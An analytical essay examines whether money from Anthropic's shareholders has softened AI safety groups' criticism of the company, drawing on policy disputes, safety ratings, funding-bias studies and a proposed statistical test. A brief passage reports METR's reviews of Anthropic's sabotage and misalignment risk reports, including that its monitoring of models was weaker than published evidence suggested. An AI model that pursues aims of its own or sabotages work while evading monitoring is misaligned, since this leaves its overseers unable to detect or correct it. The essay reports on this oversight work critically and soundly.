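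A journalist with no Open Philanthropy money exposed OpenAI's agreements. Six weeks later, the head of a group partly funded by one of Anthropic's largest investors exposed Anthropic's. The delay is weak evidence of reluctance, because Anthropic's agreements were secret and anyone who had signed one would have had to break it to tip off a critic.

The OpenAI story caused a much bigger scandal, and deserved to, because OpenAI had threatened to take away shares people had already earned. Anthropic's clauses were in severance agreements, which give departing staff a payment they would not otherwise get. But Anthropic's explanation got little scrutiny. More than a year later, one critic called McCandlish's claim about unclear wording "a straightforward lie", citing former employees who said that the clauses were explicit and that Anthropic had rejected at least one person's attempt to change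 them. A journalist could have looked for those employees in July 2024.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and follow them. Two of its three sponsors were Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy awarded the center a $5.2 million grant in late 2022.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked for large changes to the California bill. It opposed creating a new state agency to oversee frontier models and letting the state penalise developers before any harm had occurred. One critic says it also resisted mandatory safety plans, whistleblower protections and identity checks on customers, and that it resisted the identity checks because of Amazon, its investor and cloud provider. The bill's author accepted several of Anthropic's requests. In August Anthropic wrote that the bill's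 benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it outright. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored a bill that Anthropic would not support until legislators weakened it, so Open Philanthropy's money probably had not made its grantees obedient to Anthropic. Tallinn's fund recommended money for Encode after the group had fought for the same bill, which suggests that he did not require grantees to side with Anthropic either.

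Critics were still harsher about OpenAI's position. Within days of the company's letter opposing the bill, two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly called its stance disappointing. The sponsors mostly bargained with Anthropic over the wording. They had an obvious reason to, since they could use a leading AI company's support and had no hope of getting OpenAI's. From a supporter's point of view, a company that asks for amendments and then gives lukewarm approval has also behaved better than one that tries to stop the bill.

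The dispute resumed in October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked. Amodei replied publicly to Encode's Nathan Calvin in the argument that followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By then Encode had received money from Tallinn, most of whose fortune was in Anthropic, and it was still arguing with the company.

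### Weaker safety policies, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous model abilities. The new version allowed the company to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected almost at once. He pointed out that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test specially trained versions of its models and had not listed this among the changes.

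Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the EA Forum, critics objected that the company had dropped what many people had understood as a commitment to pause development if the risks became too high. Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, argued for getting companies to do more things that reduce risk without slowing them down.

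Some of the sharpest criticism came from outside the groups that safety donors usually fund. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that focuses on AI's present harms. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argued that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thought its safety policy had been flawed from the first version because it focused on distant catastrophes and neglected ordinary failures of chatbots already in use.

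Most safety grantees also care chiefly about catastrophes, so they would be unlikely to make that second criticism even with no financial tie to Anthropic. They had reason to make the first one, and in November, nine months after the change, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". AI Now responded sooner, as Elmore would predict, but a single delayed statement doesn't show that the center had kept quiet until then.

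Earlier revisions of the policy complicate the comparison further. One critic lists several commitments that Anthropic had already removed by late 2025, including one to define safeguards for its next, more dangerous class of model before training the current class. SaferAI, a French nonprofit whose main funder is Tallinn, objected within days of the October 2024 revision and lowered Anthropic's rating, although that revision was less drastic than the one in 2026.

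### What the safety grades show

Two nonprofits with ties to Tallinn grade AI companies on safety. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index uses a panel of outside experts. The institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The other nonprofit, SaferAI, rates companies on how they manage risk, using 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear power.

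| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |

Anthropic came first each time, although by December OpenAI had the same letter grade with a slightly lower score. Both organisations still gave low ratings. SaferAI described every company's risk management as weak, and Anthropic, which promotes itself on safety, got only a C+.

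*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on conflicts of interest among evaluators, notes that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on its rating method, and criticises SaferAI for not publishing a disclosure of its conflicts. But it finds SaferAI's ratings rigorous and its criticism of Anthropic specific. It says SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, though the scores it gives show only two drops, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The second drop may partly reflect a change of method, since SaferAI had switched from a five-point scale to percentages.

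Anthropic's falling scores are good evidence that Tallinn has not bought SaferAI's approval, but they don't show whether the ranking is fair. In July 2025, Anthropic led OpenAI by two percentage points. A bias too small to notice, such as giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on two or three of the 65 criteria, could have decided which company came first, but it could not have produced Anthropic's 15-point lead over Google DeepMind.

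The simplest explanation for Anthropic's lead is that it behaved somewhat better, or at least published more about what it did. Graders can only score what they can see. Long risk reports give them more to criticise as well as more to reward, but most grading schemes penalise silence more heavily than an admitted weakness.

Shared beliefs could produce the same ranking without any financial influence. Many of the organisations that monitor Anthropic employ people who see AI much as its staff do, as Transformer points out. Those views can affect the grades through the choice and weighting of criteria. Suppose two graders honestly give one company 80 out of 100 for its plans against catastrophe and 40 for preventing everyday harm, and give another company 60 for both. A grader who gives catastrophe 70% of the weight will put the first company ahead, by 68 to 60. One who gives it 30% will put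 the second company ahead, by 60 to 52.

Anthropic has a further advantage under such schemes because in 2023 it published the first policy of the kind that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute now look for. When graders check whether a company has set thresholds for dangerous abilities and planned safeguards for each, they are partly checking whether it has followed Anthropic's example. Khlaaf thinks that policy was misconceived from the start and would presumably design a different test.

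Researchers could try to separate the effect of funding from that of shared beliefs by comparing Tallinn's grantees with groups that hold the same views but have no funder tied to an AI company. This would be difficult because few safety groups have taken no money from Tallinn, Moskovitz or Bankman-Fried.

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI two D grades even though Musk had donated to the institute. But his best-known gift came eight years before he founded xAI, so the institute had less to lose by offending him than SaferAI would have by offending Tallinn.

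### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, has examined Anthropic more closely than most outside groups. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2022. Its best-known large gift since becoming independent was about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the conference company TED. METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality.

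METR is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of Tallinn's or Moskovitz's money than its prominence might suggest. But it depends on Anthropic for access. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it received the unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions to the public version and whether the redacted passages mattered to the conclusions. An evaluator that offended Anthropic could lose such access, even if the evaluator's donors didn't mind.

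METR still criticised Anthropic in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence suggested.

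METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

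A group whose main aim was to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published these reviews. They came out in the weeks before the company's stock market listing, when doubts about its safety claims could have cost the company money. METR did agree with Anthropic's main conclusion in October, but it gave a reason that was hardly flattering to the company and explained what evidence would have been more convincing. That makes it less likely that METR agreed because it needed access.

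### Critics on Tallinn's payroll

Elmore's complaint was about Open Philanthropy, but she has said that PauseAI US gets money from SFF and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn, SFF's main donor, would lose far more money than Moskovitz if a PauseAI US campaign succeeded. If owning Anthropic shares explained Open Philanthropy's refusal, Tallinn should have refused too.

PauseAI US is one of several such cases.

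| Group | Money from Anthropic's early investors | Conflict with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | SFF money | Campaigns for a halt to frontier AI |
| MIRI | $1.6m recommended by SFF in 2025 | Its president calls Anthropic's conduct inconsistent with its beliefs |
| SaferAI | Tallinn is its main funder | Has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's rating |
| Encode | $516,000 recommended by SFF in 2025 | Argued with Amodei over Anthropic's draft federal bill |
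| Lightcone Infrastructure | SFF grants | Its head exposed Anthropic's non-disparagement terms |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2m from Open Philanthropy in 2022 | Organised a public statement against Anthropic in 2026 |

All but one of these groups have received money from Tallinn or his fund. He may tolerate criticism more than other donors do, having criticised the industry himself for years. SFF's method also helps, because a group needs only one enthusiastic evaluator. Tallinn has power over the final grants, but he evidently did not use it to block these.

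The amounts call for some caution because most of MIRI's $1.6 million was a matching pledge. A donor can also fund critics who are unlikely to succeed, and PauseAI US, with three staff, was not close to stopping Anthropic. Funding a lawsuit that could force the company to withdraw a model would be a harder test of his independence.

The single entry for Open Philanthropy could mean that its grantees are more cautious, but it also funds far more technical research than SFF does, and most technical researchers have little reason to criticise a company. The Center for AI Safety made its statement four years after its Open Philanthropy grant, when it may have expected little more funding and so worried less about the funder's opinion.

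### The break in November 2026

Anthropic's relations with the safety movement broke down publicly as it prepared to list its shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns. On 18 November, the day before trading began, *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online. Its signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

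Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute both signed. Soares also published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) on the day of the listing. He did not claim to know whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he argued that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic's leaders had not. He called the company's public communications "slimy".

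More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Adler, who had criticised OpenAI's new policy in 2025, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had tried to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to that vision. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Amodei promised at the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe.

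Leaders of two organisations close to Tallinn, one that his fund supports and one that he co-founded, publicly attacked Anthropic. The attacks came at a bad time for him, because his shares were about to get a market price for the first time. Moskovitz had less at stake by then because he had already given up his shares.

The statement doesn't prove that grantees had always felt free to speak. By late 2026 Anthropic was much more powerful than two years earlier, had weakened its policy and was openly using AI to build better AI. Signatories may have sincerely trusted it in 2024 and since changed their minds, or they may have kept their doubts to themselves until they could voice them as part of a crowd. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, and no funder could easily punish that many people.

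The signatories had very different reasons for disliking Anthropic, and few of them would agree on what it should do instead. Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they included Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed, and both have business interests in the AI industry.

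The Center for AI Safety announced in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, it explained in its newsletter that it had led the effort. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had become an adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of $1 and no shares. With no equity, he would not have profited from a fall in Anthropic's price, but a reader on 18 November would have wanted to know that the organiser had ties to a competitor, just as readers of the 2023 pause letter would have wanted to know about Musk's plans.

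## What studies of funding bias elsewhere suggest, and how to test for it here

Several of Tallinn's grantees have publicly attacked Anthropic, but these examples can't show whether his grantees as a whole would have been harsher with a different funder. Researchers in medicine and nutrition have a better way to look for a funding effect, a tendency for research or advocacy to favour the interests of whoever paid for it. They collect many studies, sort them by funder and compare the conclusions.

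### Drug trials and soft drinks

The largest body of evidence on funding bias concerns drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

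Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias probably entered when the authors described their findings.

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate a company's funding of a drug trial from its financial ties to the scientists who run it. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and looked for ties between the drug's maker and each trial's first and last authors, such as consulting fees, travel money or shares. Of the 132 trials with such a tie, 78% had a positive result, compared with 52% of the other 63. After adjustment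 for who funded the trial, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when an investigator had a tie. This odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1.5.

In the same analysis, company funding itself was not linked to positive results. Lundh found this unexpected and hard to interpret, according to *Investigators financial ties come under close scrutiny* in Applied Clinical Trials. Investigators had personal ties in 84% of the company-funded trials and 31% of the others, so the effects of funding and personal ties are hard to separate. If personal ties matter more, a safety researcher who owns Anthropic shares is a bigger worry than one whose grant comes from a shareholder.

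The nutrition study is smaller but more carefully blinded. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two researchers judged the conclusions without knowing the sponsors, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. None of the experiments funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. Across all types of article, industry-funded articles had 7.61 times the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. But that comparison used at most 76 articles, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.27 to 45.73.

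Lesser and colleagues also counted an unfavourable conclusion about a competitor's product as good for the sponsor, since a dairy group, for example, may welcome a study that finds soft drinks harmful. A donor with Anthropic shares is in a similar position when a grantee criticises OpenAI.

*A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found that industry-funded studies in three nutrition journals had fewer statistically significant main findings than studies without funding. This is a weak counterexample to funding bias, because a significant finding can be unfavorable to the sponsor.

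### How accurate research can still favour the funder

A funder can influence the evidence by choosing which questions are studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise and 10% at highly processed food. An accurate study of exercise and obesity can still draw attention away from the sponsor's product.

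The choice of comparison matters too. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A drug can beat a placebo in a sound trial and still be worse than a competitor's drug. Companies and researchers can also delay or drop unwelcome results. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 15.5% of whom admitted changing a study's design, methods or results because of pressure from a funder.

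Each of these could happen in AI safety without anyone lying. An evaluator could test Claude mainly for the dangers Anthropic has prepared for, compare it with a model from Anthropic's least careful rival, or publish reassuring results months sooner than worrying ones.

Funders can also create bias without influencing any researcher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. The researchers could work freely and sincerely, but the funding helped them become prominent in the field. A safety donor could create bias in the same way by funding people who already believe that careful companies should build advanced AI.

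### Company money in computing research

Ties to companies are common in computing research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked authors' employers on 58,687 papers about language technology, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author worked for a company on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg treated every such affiliation as a conflict of interest but did not test whether it changed the papers' conclusions.

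Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that influence is already well under way in research on technology. In one of their examples, researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, looked for benefits to users' wellbeing and accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. When Meta and outside academics studied possible political harm, they used a stricter standard. In one of these studies, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The researchers called this insignificant because the probability of a chance result was 7.6% after they corrected for testing many outcomes, although it would have passed the 10% test. Such corrections are often good practice, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but a company that can choose its standard study by study can make the evidence for benefits look stronger than the evidence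 for harms.

The best-known warning about funding bias compares AI research with tobacco research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla ask readers to imagine a health policy conference largely funded by cigarette companies. They also report that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell draw on Abdalla and Abdalla's paper in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

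That figure includes professors who won a single small award years ago, and it doesn't measure what anyone wrote afterwards. Tobacco is also an extreme case, because the companies spent decades hiding evidence that their main product killed people. A computer scientist with a Google grant may be working on something unrelated to the safety of Google's products.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" that did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including the head of AI research at Meta. The publishers later added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Readers had good reason to want that information, though the authors might have held the same views without the ties.

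### Grants to advocacy groups

Many AI safety groups try to persuade governments, so studies of advocacy may be a better guide than studies of drug trials. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched grants from the foundations of large companies with the public comments that US federal agencies received on proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. In the year after receiving a grant, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor company had commented on. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than at other times.

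The researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, so a nonprofit that had always agreed with its donor would not produce this result. They suggest that the nonprofits may have changed their comments in return for money, or that the companies may have paid groups that happened to agree with them on a particular rule. Even in the second case, regulators who didn't know about the grant would have mistaken a subsidised opinion for an independent one. The agencies' discussions of the final rules were more similar to a company's comments when its recent grantees had also commented.

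In one example, the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, with no formal conditions, to a children's dentistry association. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the gift it called the evidence "unclear".

A Canadian study found no such difference. *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin 2019) examined what patient groups told officials deciding whether public drug plans should pay for certain medicines. Groups with money from the drug's maker were positive in 88% of 216 submissions. Groups with no drug company money were positive in 22 of 23 (96%).

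This doesn't show that the money had no effect. Patients usually want more treatments, so nearly every group was positive and money could hardly have made them more so. Only 23 submissions came from groups with no company money, too few to reveal a modest effect. Wider reviews have not settled the question. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* concludes that the effect of funding on patient organisations' views "remains unclear". *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites another review, in which four studies found that funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. But it also notes that companies prefer to fund groups that already agree with them.

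### Why the results transfer only partly

In a sponsored drug trial, the company pays for a study of its own product and often controls the data. In AI safety, a donor who owns shares gives money to a grantmaker, which funds a group that may criticise any company or none. The donor's influence can weaken at each step, because the grantmaker's staff may ignore the donor's shares and the group may not know about them. The donor may also want the criticism, as Tallinn seems to, whereas a drug company rarely wants its drug to fail.

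For these reasons, the effect in AI safety is probably weaker than in drug trials. But safety groups have more freedom in what they write. Researchers usually register a drug trial and name its main outcome in advance, while a safety group can decide whether to respond to each company announcement as it comes out. Its reports resemble reviews and opinion pieces more than trials. In *The ties that bind*, Lundh and Bero (2017) say that people who write reviews, editorials and letters also tend to favour companies to which they have personal financial ties, including shares. They describe earlier evidence on trial authors as conflicting.

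The nearest parallel to a donor with shares in AI companies is the health foundations that Stuckler and colleagues studied. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, for example, funded programmes to help people stop smoking while holding over $800 million of shares in Johnson & Johnson, which makes products that help people quit. The holding gave the foundation a financial reason to support a cause that was good for public health anyway. Stuckler and colleagues could not tell whether such ties had led to any particular decision.

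### A test for AI safety groups

A researcher could look for a funding effect by checking whether groups become less critical of Anthropic, relative to OpenAI, after they get money from a donor or grantmaker who owns Anthropic shares or has close family or staff ties to the company. Groups without such funding would show how criticism of the two companies was changing anyway.

The count should cover several years before and after each group's first grant. The "after" period should begin when the group applies, because applicants may soften their tone while they wait for a decision. The researcher should get funding records from grantmakers as well as from the groups, since people don't always disclose their ties. Ahn and colleagues found 34 trial investigators with financial ties missing from their papers, all of whom had the chance to declare them.

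Next, coders would count each separate public criticism of either company, counting a joint statement once, however many people signed it. They should work from texts with the names of the group, the company and its products removed. They also need clear rules and practice examples. In Lexchin's study, two readers agreed only moderately on which submissions were positive, mostly because they were unsure what counted as neutral.

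Suppose the counts came out as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Groups and period | Criticisms of Anthropic | Criticisms of OpenAI | Anthropic divided by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-linked funding, before | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Lab-linked funding, after | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| No lab-linked funding, before | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| No lab-linked funding, after | 48 | 80 | 0.6 |

The funded groups' ratio fell from 0.5 to 0.3, or 0.6 times its earlier level, while the other groups' ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.6, or 1.2 times its earlier level. Dividing 0.6 by 1.2 gives a ratio of ratios of 0.5. If the funded groups had followed the others' trend, they would have made 60 criticisms of Anthropic for their 100 of OpenAI, but they made only 30. A result of 1 would mean that both sets of groups had changed in the same way, and a result above 1 that the funded groups had become relatively harsher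 on Anthropic.

The ratio would also fall if the funded groups said as much about Anthropic but more about OpenAI. An Anthropic shareholder could benefit either way, so the researcher should report the count for each company as well as the ratio.

Even an apparent halving might be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval with these 468 criticisms runs from about 0.23 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no difference). If the counts stayed in roughly the same proportions, ruling out 1 would take about 3,600 criticisms for an estimate of 0.75 and about 27,000 for an estimate of 0.9. These figures assume that each criticism is independent, but groups often repeat themselves and copy each other. The test could therefore detect a large funding effect but would probably miss a small one.

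### What could mislead the test

The grantmaker may have chosen groups that were already warming to Anthropic, in which case their ratio might have fallen to 0.3 even without the grant. Applicants that narrowly missed a grant would make a better comparison, but grantmakers don't usually publish their names. If a grantmaker funds only groups that have always been gentle with Anthropic, its choice of grantees protects the company, but the result will still be close to 1 because the groups' behaviour won't change after the grant.

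Differences in the companies' conduct cancel out only if all the groups watch for the same things. Suppose OpenAI cuts back its testing of whether its models can help make biological weapons, a subject that only the funded groups follow, and 40 of their 100 later criticisms of OpenAI are about this. Without those 40, the funded groups' ratio would have stayed at 0.5 and the ratio of ratios would be 0.83, so the cutback would have produced most of the apparent effect.

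Researchers could reduce this problem by focusing on similar conduct at both companies, such as the secret non-disparagement terms that came to light in 2024. They would list every group that works on the subject and record which ones commented within a month. This would also count the groups that said nothing, which a tally of published criticism leaves out.

Shared beliefs are harder to control for. Lesser and colleagues argue that researchers' personal opinions tend to cancel out across a large field, while financial interests push in one direction. This argument is weaker in AI safety, where a few funders choose many of the groups and often prefer people who think as they do. If people who fear an AI catastrophe came to trust Anthropic during the study period, and the comparison groups mostly worried about copyright or jobs, a change of opinion would look like an effect of money.

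The researcher could match groups by what they had published about AI risk before applying for the grant. When a donor gives up the shares, as Moskovitz has, the researcher could also compare how grantees treat the company before and after they learn of it. If the shares were making grantees gentler, the effect should fade, but it should change little if similar beliefs were the cause.

Bertrand and colleagues ran a similar test on corporate donations. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, but leave the comparison to future studies. In the dispute over Anthropic's backers, Muehlhauser and Elmore both argued from individual cases. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could make a proper test much easier by giving outside researchers confidential access to their records of rejected applicants.

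## 2025 and 2026: Moskovitz and Tuna give up their Anthropic shares

In early 2025, about four years after investing in Anthropic, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told The New York Times that they did this to avoid personally profiting from selling the stock once it was publicly traded, according to the article that Jacobine reproduced. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. The Times published the article on 19 November 2026, the day the stock began trading.

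Tallinn, who invested in the same round, has kept his shares. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit if Anthropic does well, but the groups they fund might still benefit. That depends on who controls the nonprofit, whether it has sold the shares and what it does with the money.

### Where the shares went

A year earlier, Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) had described a $500 million stake that the couple had moved into "a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest its returns". The Times wrote that the stake would be worth billions. Both can be right if the stake was worth $500 million around the time of the transfer, because Anthropic's share price rose greatly afterwards.

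Coacci listed the transfer among the couple's AI safety gifts, next to the $30 million for OpenAI. This suggests the proceeds will go to safety groups, but "reinvest" could also mean that the nonprofit will buy other investments.

In a post on X calling for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, Bass (2026) claimed that the nonprofit is Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation. He wrote that the stake had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

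Good Ventures is an obvious candidate to have received the shares, but the couple have not confirmed it. The matching $500 million figure is weak evidence, since Bass could have taken it from Fortune. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which collects the foundation's tax filings, shows total assets of $7.9 billion in June 2024, before the transfer. If those assets kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be just under half of the combined total, so Bass's description is roughly plausible. Later filings should settle the question, because US private foundations must list their investments. But if the couple used a donor-advised fund, a charity account from which they recommend grants, the public filings would not identify their shares.

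It is also unknown whether the nonprofit has sold its stake. It can't have sold a stake of that size in the stock market listing, where existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in total, but it could have found private buyers earlier.

### What it would mean if Good Ventures holds them

Moskovitz and Tuna would still control the shares, since they were two of the foundation's three directors in the June 2024 filing. The third was Divesh Makan, apparently the partner of the same name at the investment firm ICONIQ. ICONIQ led a later Anthropic funding round, and Makan praised the company in the announcement. None of the three would be an obvious choice to judge impartially whether the foundation should keep its Anthropic shares.

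Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz and Tuna would therefore oversee the shares and also have a large say in the grants.

Some of those grants go to AI safety. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $3 million for MATS, which trains safety researchers, $2.5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and about the same for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz were close to giving at the rate needed to spend all their money, so extra billions from Anthropic would probably lead to larger grants fairly soon.

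In that case, the transfer may have tied safety groups more closely to Anthropic's share price. The couple could have spent the profits on anything, including themselves, but a foundation must spend them on charity, and safety is one of this foundation's main causes. The transfer deals well with the couple's own profit, which was the concern Levine gave as the reason for it, but not with a grantee's hope that a rising share price will pay for next year's budget.

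Bass goes much further, saying that Anthropic has built a "regulatory capture machine", that METR is on its payroll, and that METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did. But METR takes no donations from AI companies, and its harsh reviews of Anthropic don't fit his theory.

If Good Ventures' Anthropic shares became worthless, the foundation would still have roughly the $7.9 billion it had in 2024, enough for about ten years of the couple's giving through Coefficient at the 2025 rate. So the prediction of collapse is also wrong, at least for Good Ventures. Grantees would lose growth they had hoped for, which might make some of them cautious, but few would have to close.

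By default, Coefficient sends equity from AI investments to a malaria charity, which could remove even that incentive. If that default covers the Anthropic shares, safety groups have little to gain from them. Levine could have cleared this up by naming the nonprofit and the causes it will support. He may have had good reasons not to, such as sparing the nonprofit many requests for money, but his silence makes accusations like Bass's harder to rebut.

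### Moskovitz's call to slow down

Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, "not racing". He added, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Investors had just given the company more than $80 billion.

By then, however, a slowdown would not have cost him any personal wealth, though it might have cost his philanthropy a great deal. If the nonprofit still held $7.7 billion of shares, a 10% fall in their value would have cost it $770 million, about as much as the couple gave through Coefficient in 2025. That loss could matter to him as much as a personal one, so his statement is some evidence that the shares have not kept him from speaking out. If the nonprofit had already sold the shares, his statement put no money at risk.

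The demand was also less daring than it would have been a few years earlier. In *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein described pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that in September Sam Altman had called a stock market debut "ill-advised", while Anthropic pressed ahead with its own.

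Anthropic's pledge depended on what its rivals did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market filing that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not otherwise slow down on its own. Moskovitz named Anthropic but asked the whole industry to slow down, which is close to what Anthropic said it wanted. He would have shown more independence by asking Anthropic to slow down even if OpenAI did not.

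If owning the shares had discouraged Moskovitz from speaking critically, he should have become more critical after giving them up. His sharpest known statement did come afterwards, but by then AI had advanced quickly and Anthropic had weakened its safety policy, and either could explain the change. The effect on his grantees is no easier to judge. Some may have learned of the transfer when it happened, some from Fortune that November and others from the Times a year later, so a researcher comparing their criticism before and after would not know which date to use.

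### Five ways to handle a stake

The hypothetical donor described earlier owns 1% of a $500 billion AI company, a stake worth $5 billion, and gives $50 million a year to safety groups. The donor could keep the stake, promise it to charity, move it to a nonprofit, sell it or put it in a blind trust, where an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds.

| Arrangement | Who gains if the price rises | Who votes the shares | The safety grant budget |
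|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares | The donor | The donor | $50m a year, or more if the donor feels richer |
| Pledge them | The donor for now, the promised causes later | The donor, until the transfer | $50m a year now, and a later sum that depends on the price |
| Move them to a nonprofit the donor controls | The nonprofit and its causes | The donor, as a director | Rises and falls with the price |
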